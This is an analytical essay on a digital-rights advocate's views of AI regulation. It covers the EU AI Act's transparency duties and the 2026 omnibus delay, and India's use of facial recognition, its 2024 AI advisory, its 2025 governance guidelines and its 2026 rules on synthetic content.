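Sinha was working from a draft. The adopted wording, in the European Commission's *Article 13*, refers to "deployers" where the draft had "users". Both words mean the organisation that runs the system, but "deployers" makes it plainer that the article does not entitle a rejected applicant to anything. The provider must inform the bank, and has to include information for interpreting the output only "where applicable", which is weaker than Sinha's reading suggests. Busuioc and colleagues warned that a provider could argue that instructions and performance statistics were enough to comply with the draft, and the adopted text still allows that argument. Article 14 kept the main features Sinha discussed.

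Article 86 of the EU AI Act, which Sinha did not discuss, comes closest to a duty to give reasons. It lets a person obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies to private companies as well as public bodies. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, but only if the system is listed in Annex III, excluding critical infrastructure. Other laws can restrict the right, and it does not apply where EU law already provides the same one. It also does not require the deployer to change a bad decision.

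The duty to give reasons is the part of Sinha's argument that applies best to companies. American lenders already have to give reasons, and a rejected borrower has the same need to understand the decision whoever made it. The rule on relevant considerations is harder to apply, because a public body's statute indicates what it should consider, while a lender has no equivalent beyond laws such as those against discrimination. The duty to exercise discretion suits companies least, because a lender can normally refuse everyone who scores below 60, whereas an agency with discretion must be willing to consider an exception. Sinha suggests that supervisors in companies use public law ideas such as reasonableness and necessity, but this would be a new obligation, and he needs a separate argument for imposing it.

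### The EU's delay

The EU has since postponed most of the duties Sinha wrote about. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), signed on 8 July 2026 and in force since late that month, changed the dates on which they apply:

| High-risk systems | Articles 13 and 14 apply from |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as loan scoring and recruitment | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
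| AI in regulated products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already in use before the rules apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

The official justification is that the technical standards companies need in order to comply were late, as were the national bodies that would assess them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the standards bodies did miss deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard for high-risk systems in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

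The regulation leaves unclear whether the right to an explanation in Article 86 already applies. The omnibus does not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions, so the right appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. A rejected applicant could argue that she only needs to show that the lender's system is listed in Annex III. The lender could answer that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply in December 2027, and that the exemption for existing systems covers the whole Act, including Article 86.

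Sinha became head of EDRi in December 2025, shortly after the European Commission proposed the omnibus. In his foreword to EDRi's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), he wrote that the EU had entered "an era of deregulation" that was diluting hard-won digital rights. He said the wider cuts to protective laws were happening "in the guise of simplification".

His organisation was blunter about the omnibus itself, urging members of the European Parliament to reject it in EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position with eight other groups. The groups warned that the exemption for existing systems gives companies an incentive to release products before the deadline. They also objected to a change in the Act's public database. Providers that judge a system used in a high-risk area not to be high-risk must still register it, but they no longer have to publish their reasons. This change was probably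 especially unwelcome to Sinha, who had spent years arguing that decision-makers should explain their decisions.

The omnibus also disappointed critics who think the Act is too strict. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes while giving Brussels more time.

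## Sinha on AI policy in India and the Global South

India had no general AI law when the EU was postponing its rules for high-risk systems, but Indian police forces and welfare departments had been buying AI systems for years. Sinha has covered these systems mostly in articles for Tech Policy Press. The articles focus more on which laws let the government use or restrict a system than on how to explain a decision.

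### Facial recognition without a statute

Facial recognition software converts measurements of a face, such as the distance between the eyes, into a numerical template. It can verify a person's identity by comparing their face with one stored template, or identify a stranger by searching a database. In *The Landscape of Facial Recognition Technologies in India* (2024), Sinha surveyed both uses and found that they had spread rapidly over five years, especially in government.

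| Use | Examples in Sinha's survey |
|---|---|
| Policing | The National Crime Records Bureau sought bids in June 2019 for a national system, with photographs from passport, prison and other government databases |
| Food rations | Telangana sought 17,500 ration-shop devices that could include face recognition |
| Pensions | The central government launched an app in 2021 to check that pensioners are alive |
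| Voting | Telangana tested face recognition at 10 polling stations in 2022, and Karnataka ran a pilot in 2023 |
| Phone companies | The Aadhaar authority wanted at least 10 percent of identity checks to use faces, but the telecommunications department paused the plan |

Several of these figures come from tenders and pilots, so they are better evidence of what officials wanted than of what they now use.

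The police system worries Sinha most because it identifies strangers rather than verifying known people. The original tender would have connected it to CCTV cameras nationwide. After civil society groups objected, the bureau promised not to connect it to any camera, but added crime-scene images and videos to the list of sources. Sinha suspects that this addition conflicts with the promise.

Identification is also more prone to error than verification because each search makes many comparisons. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different faces once in 100,000 comparisons. A ration shop that compares each customer with a single photograph would rarely accept an impostor, but a police search of 10 million photographs would return about 100 innocent people.

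Sinha's legal objection applies however accurate the software is and however fully each match is explained. Under the *Puttaswamy* privacy judgment, the state may restrict privacy only if a law authorises it, the aim is legitimate and the measure is proportionate. The bureau argued that its cabinet approval was enough. Sinha replies that cabinet approval is not a statute, so the system fails the first requirement.

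He also argues that many uses are unnecessary, since schools and offices can take attendance without scanning faces. This argument is convincing for attendance but less so for welfare. The Aadhaar authority adopted face scans because fingerprint and iris checks kept failing, and people whose fingerprints cannot be read may welcome another way to prove their identity. Judging whether a less intrusive method would work equally well requires failure rates for each method, which Sinha does not give.

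A person can easily check a verification result. A shopkeeper can compare the customer with her photograph, but this helps her only if he can overrule the device. Sinha noticed a similar problem in Karnataka's voting pilot, where it was unclear what officials would do when the software failed to recognise a genuine voter.

Data protection law may not fill the gap. In a 2025 update for Scroll.in, *India's embrace of dangerous facial recognition technology is great for AI*, Sinha pointed out that India's 2023 data protection act lets the government exempt state bodies on grounds as broad as public order. Those bodies could easily include the police.

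### Caste and police records

A police database also reflects whom the police have chosen to watch. In *Linking Caste and Surveillance*, a chapter in the *Cambridge Handbook of Race and Surveillance*, Sinha and Trikanad (2023) argue that digital governance has legitimised caste discrimination in India. They begin with the constitution's promise of equality, which India has pursued through a right to equality and reserved places in public jobs and education. They nevertheless describe caste and tribal identity as India's most important vectors of discrimination.

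The surveillance they describe began well before computers. Kwet's introduction to the handbook, *The Golden Age of Racial Surveillance*, summarises their account of how British rulers classified whole tribes as "criminal" on the theory that their members were genetically prone to crime. The authorities could relocate a tribe, control its members' movements with passes and inspect their homes. Police also kept "historical sheets", which put people accused of crimes on surveillance lists.

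A modern database could continue this pattern without recording anyone's caste. If police photograph one community twice as often as another with the same crime rate, a search will tend to return more of its members. Explaining a single match would not reveal the problem. An auditor would have to compare match rates across communities, which would require knowing people's caste, and that is sensitive information.

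### The 2024 advisory

Sinha applies the same test of legal authority when the government restricts AI. On 1 March 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory telling platforms to obtain its "explicit permission" before offering "unreliable" AI models to Indian users. It also told them to label synthetic media and prevent bias and threats to elections. The advisory followed a public row over Google Gemini's answer to a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist.

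In *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory* (2024), Sinha called the advisory "ill-conceived and poorly drafted". An advisory can explain existing law but has no statutory force, and this one cited no provision that let the ministry demand prior approval. It also did not define terms such as "unreliable", which made it almost impossible to comply with.

The minister responsible, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then said on social media that the advisory applied only to "significant platforms" and that permission would protect them from liability. Sinha pointed out that the relevant law does not define "platform". He also asked what power the ministry had to offer this protection and why it would deny it to startups.

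The ministry replaced the advisory on 15 March. According to IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI*, the ministry dropped the permission requirement but still told companies to label the output of unreliable models as fallible. The change removed Sinha's main objection but left the vague terms in place. In *India's Nimble AI Approach*, Nachiappan (2024) saw the retreat as evidence of the government's agility. Two weeks is quick, but the ministry could have avoided the confusion by consulting companies and lawyers before it issued the advisory.

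### India as a source of ideas

Sinha treats India as a source of regulatory ideas as well as a warning. EDRi credits him with a paper on what the EU can learn from India's regulatory innovations in data governance and how to apply them, but gives no title or date.

In an earlier paper, *Community Data and Decisional Autonomy*, Sinha and Basu (2021) make a similar case to poorer countries. They present "community data", the idea that a group can have a claim over data about it, as an Indian legal innovation for emerging economies. They connect it to Indian policies, several of them still unfinished, that were meant to reduce the power imbalance between big technology companies and citizens and to use data for development. The idea fits Sinha's later work on group rights, but someone has to represent the community. If the state does, the policy could reduce citizens' protection against their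 own government even as it protects them better from companies.

### The case for not leading with regulation

In November 2025 the ministry published the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), written by a committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras. The ministry's secretary, S. Krishnan, described a "conscious and deliberate approach of not leading with regulation". In *India's New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing*, Sinha (2025) replied that the guidelines gave the government something to show at its AI summit in February 2026 and otherwise achieved little.

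The committee favors restraint because, it argues, existing laws already cover many of the risks. Criminal law applies to someone who impersonates another person with a deepfake, for example, and data protection law applies to a company that trains a model on personal data without consent. The committee wants regulators such as the Reserve Bank of India to govern how their own sectors use AI, and sees no need for now to regulate the technology itself. It hopes that wide adoption will bring growth, jobs and services in more Indian languages, and fears that heavy rules would slow this down. Voluntary measures could meanwhile produce evidence for binding rules later.

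The EU's delay gives this argument some support, but one of India's existing laws, the data protection act, is not ready either. It takes full effect only on 13 May 2027, according to *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (Nadkarni, 2026).

The committee's plan to gather evidence first also has a weakness. Its proposed national database of AI incidents would let organisations report their own mistakes without fear of penalties, which should encourage honest companies to report. But a family can't report that software cancelled its ration card if it never learns this happened. Without some duty to tell people about automated decisions, the database will probably miss many of the harms that concern Sinha.

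### Sinha's criticisms of the guidelines

Sinha says the guidelines rely largely on self-regulation, and he is mostly right. The committee favours voluntary codes, self-certification and pressure from competitors, with rewards such as public recognition for companies that take part. It also wants compulsory grievance procedures and human oversight in sensitive sectors, but these recommendations bind nobody until a ministry or regulator acts. Sinha is less convincing when he presents the proposed AI Governance Group as part of the move towards self-regulation. The committee designed it as a body of ministries, regulators and government advisers, with no companies among the suggested members.

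He also says that the committee sees AI as an extension of India's digital public infrastructure, which consists of shared systems such as Aadhaar, UPI for payments and DigiLocker for official documents. The committee recommends integrating AI with such systems, and argues that they could make AI affordable for countries in the Global South that lack computing infrastructure. Sinha also sees a strategic motive, because India can benefit from its reputation for public infrastructure even if its AI companies struggle to compete.

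The committee overreaches when it claims this infrastructure can ensure that AI is private and transparent by design. A shared identity system makes it easier to expand good services, but also to spread mistakes, as the mass deletions from Telangana's voter rolls suggest. The committee is more careful about DEPA, a system that lets people share data through digital consent tokens. Sinha says the guidelines tout it as a possible answer to the conflict between privacy and innovation. But the committee also warns that the privacy technology can make models perform worse, and that DEPA does little to control what a model does after training.

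On liability, Sinha finds the guidelines "conspicuously light". The committee proposes a graded system in which a company's responsibility depends on what it does, how much risk it creates and how careful it has been. It also identifies a gap in the Information Technology Act of 2000. The act protects intermediaries that merely carry other people's content, a category broad enough to include cyber cafes, but this protection probably does not cover many systems that generate content. The committee diagnoses the problem better than Sinha's summary suggests, but he is right that it offers little remedy. In *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a summary for the February summit, the government's Press Information Bureau acknowledged "insufficient clarity" about how to divide liability between developers, deployers and users.

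Much of the committee's discussion of liability also concerns online content. If a vendor's model wrongly cancelled a family's ration card, rules about intermediaries would hardly help, because nobody would have published anything. The committee does not explain how to divide responsibility between the vendor and the welfare office that acted on the model's output, or how the family would get compensation.

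Sinha exaggerates when he says the guidelines are specific only about deepfakes. The committee asks for a review of the law against prenatal sex selection, because AI that reads medical scans could reveal the sex of a foetus. It supports a copyright exception for training AI models. It also takes loss of control over AI seriously and suggests circuit breakers for systems that act too fast for people to supervise. Sinha does not discuss this part of the guidelines. But he is right about the committee's priorities. It calls for "immediate action" on deepfakes, and none of its recommendations mentions facial recognition.

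### "Understandable by Design"

Sinha's article does not discuss "Understandable by Design", the principle closest to his work. The principle requires AI systems to come with clear explanations and disclosures that help users and regulators understand how a system works, what it means for the user and what outcomes its deployer intends. The committee agrees with Sinha that information should be tailored to its readers.

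But when a welfare office runs a model, the user is an official, not the family. The principle also concerns the system in general and does not require anyone to give reasons for a particular decision. It applies only "to the extent technically feasible", so the weakest duties could apply to the most opaque models. In Sinha's approach, an opaque model is a reason to demand more human checking.

The committee comes closer to Sinha's view when it recommends involving people at critical decision points, so that they can review or override an AI system's output before it does harm. This resembles his retrospective adequation, but the committee does not specify what information reviewers should have or how they should judge whether the output is justified.

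### What changed in 2026

India's first binding AI rules cover synthetic content, the subject Sinha had accused the government of singling out. Nadkarni reports in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* that rules in force since 20 February 2026 require platforms to detect, label and restrict harmful AI-generated content. According to the Press Information Bureau, the rules also shorten the time platforms have to take it down. India therefore no longer relies on self-regulation for deepfakes. Sinha's complaint about the narrow focus still stands, because labelling videos doesn't help people affected by other uses of AI, such as rejected loan applicants.

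The ministry soon proposed draft amendments that went further. They would require labels on visual content to stay clearly visible throughout, and platforms would have to embed permanent identifiers that trace the content to the system that made it. The Editors Guild of India and other press bodies demanded that the ministry withdraw the draft, and the Software Freedom Law Centre warned of "unprecedented amounts of digital censorship". Leading with regulation can also threaten rights, as the 2024 advisory had already suggested.

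In April the government created the AI Governance and Economic Group, a version of the body that Ravindran's committee had proposed. It will sort uses of AI into ones to deploy, pilot or defer, which could in principle delay a risky system such as facial recognition in policing. But Nadkarni notes that the government left out the sector regulators, including the Reserve Bank and the Data Protection Board. This is odd because the policy depends on those regulators to enforce existing law.

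On 24 June the Reserve Bank, acting on its own, published draft guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their models, including AI systems and models bought from other companies. The guidance is the best evidence so far for the government's sector-by-sector approach, and it could apply to the credit-scoring systems that Sinha often uses as examples. However, it was still a draft, and managing a model's risks is different from giving a borrower reasons for a decision.

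The courts have shown that existing law can correct AI mistakes when they are easy to check. On 2 July the Supreme Court set aside the orders of two company law tribunals because they relied on fake precedents generated by AI. Anyone with access to the law reports can check whether a judgment exists, but a borrower has no similar way to check a credit score.

The government may now be moving away from its original position. In December 2024 the minister for electronics and information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told parliament that an AI law needed much more consensus. On 11 June 2026 he said in an interview that India needed a new AI-specific law because the world had changed so much since the Information Technology Act of 2000. As of early July there was no bill. Nadkarni thought the new rules might become part of a long-planned overhaul of that act.

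A new law could settle the questions about liability that Sinha raised and give facial recognition the statutory basis and limits it lacks. Its effect will depend partly on its scope. If it mainly updates the rules for online platforms, it may clarify who is responsible for a deepfake but not require a welfare office to explain why it cancelled a ration card.
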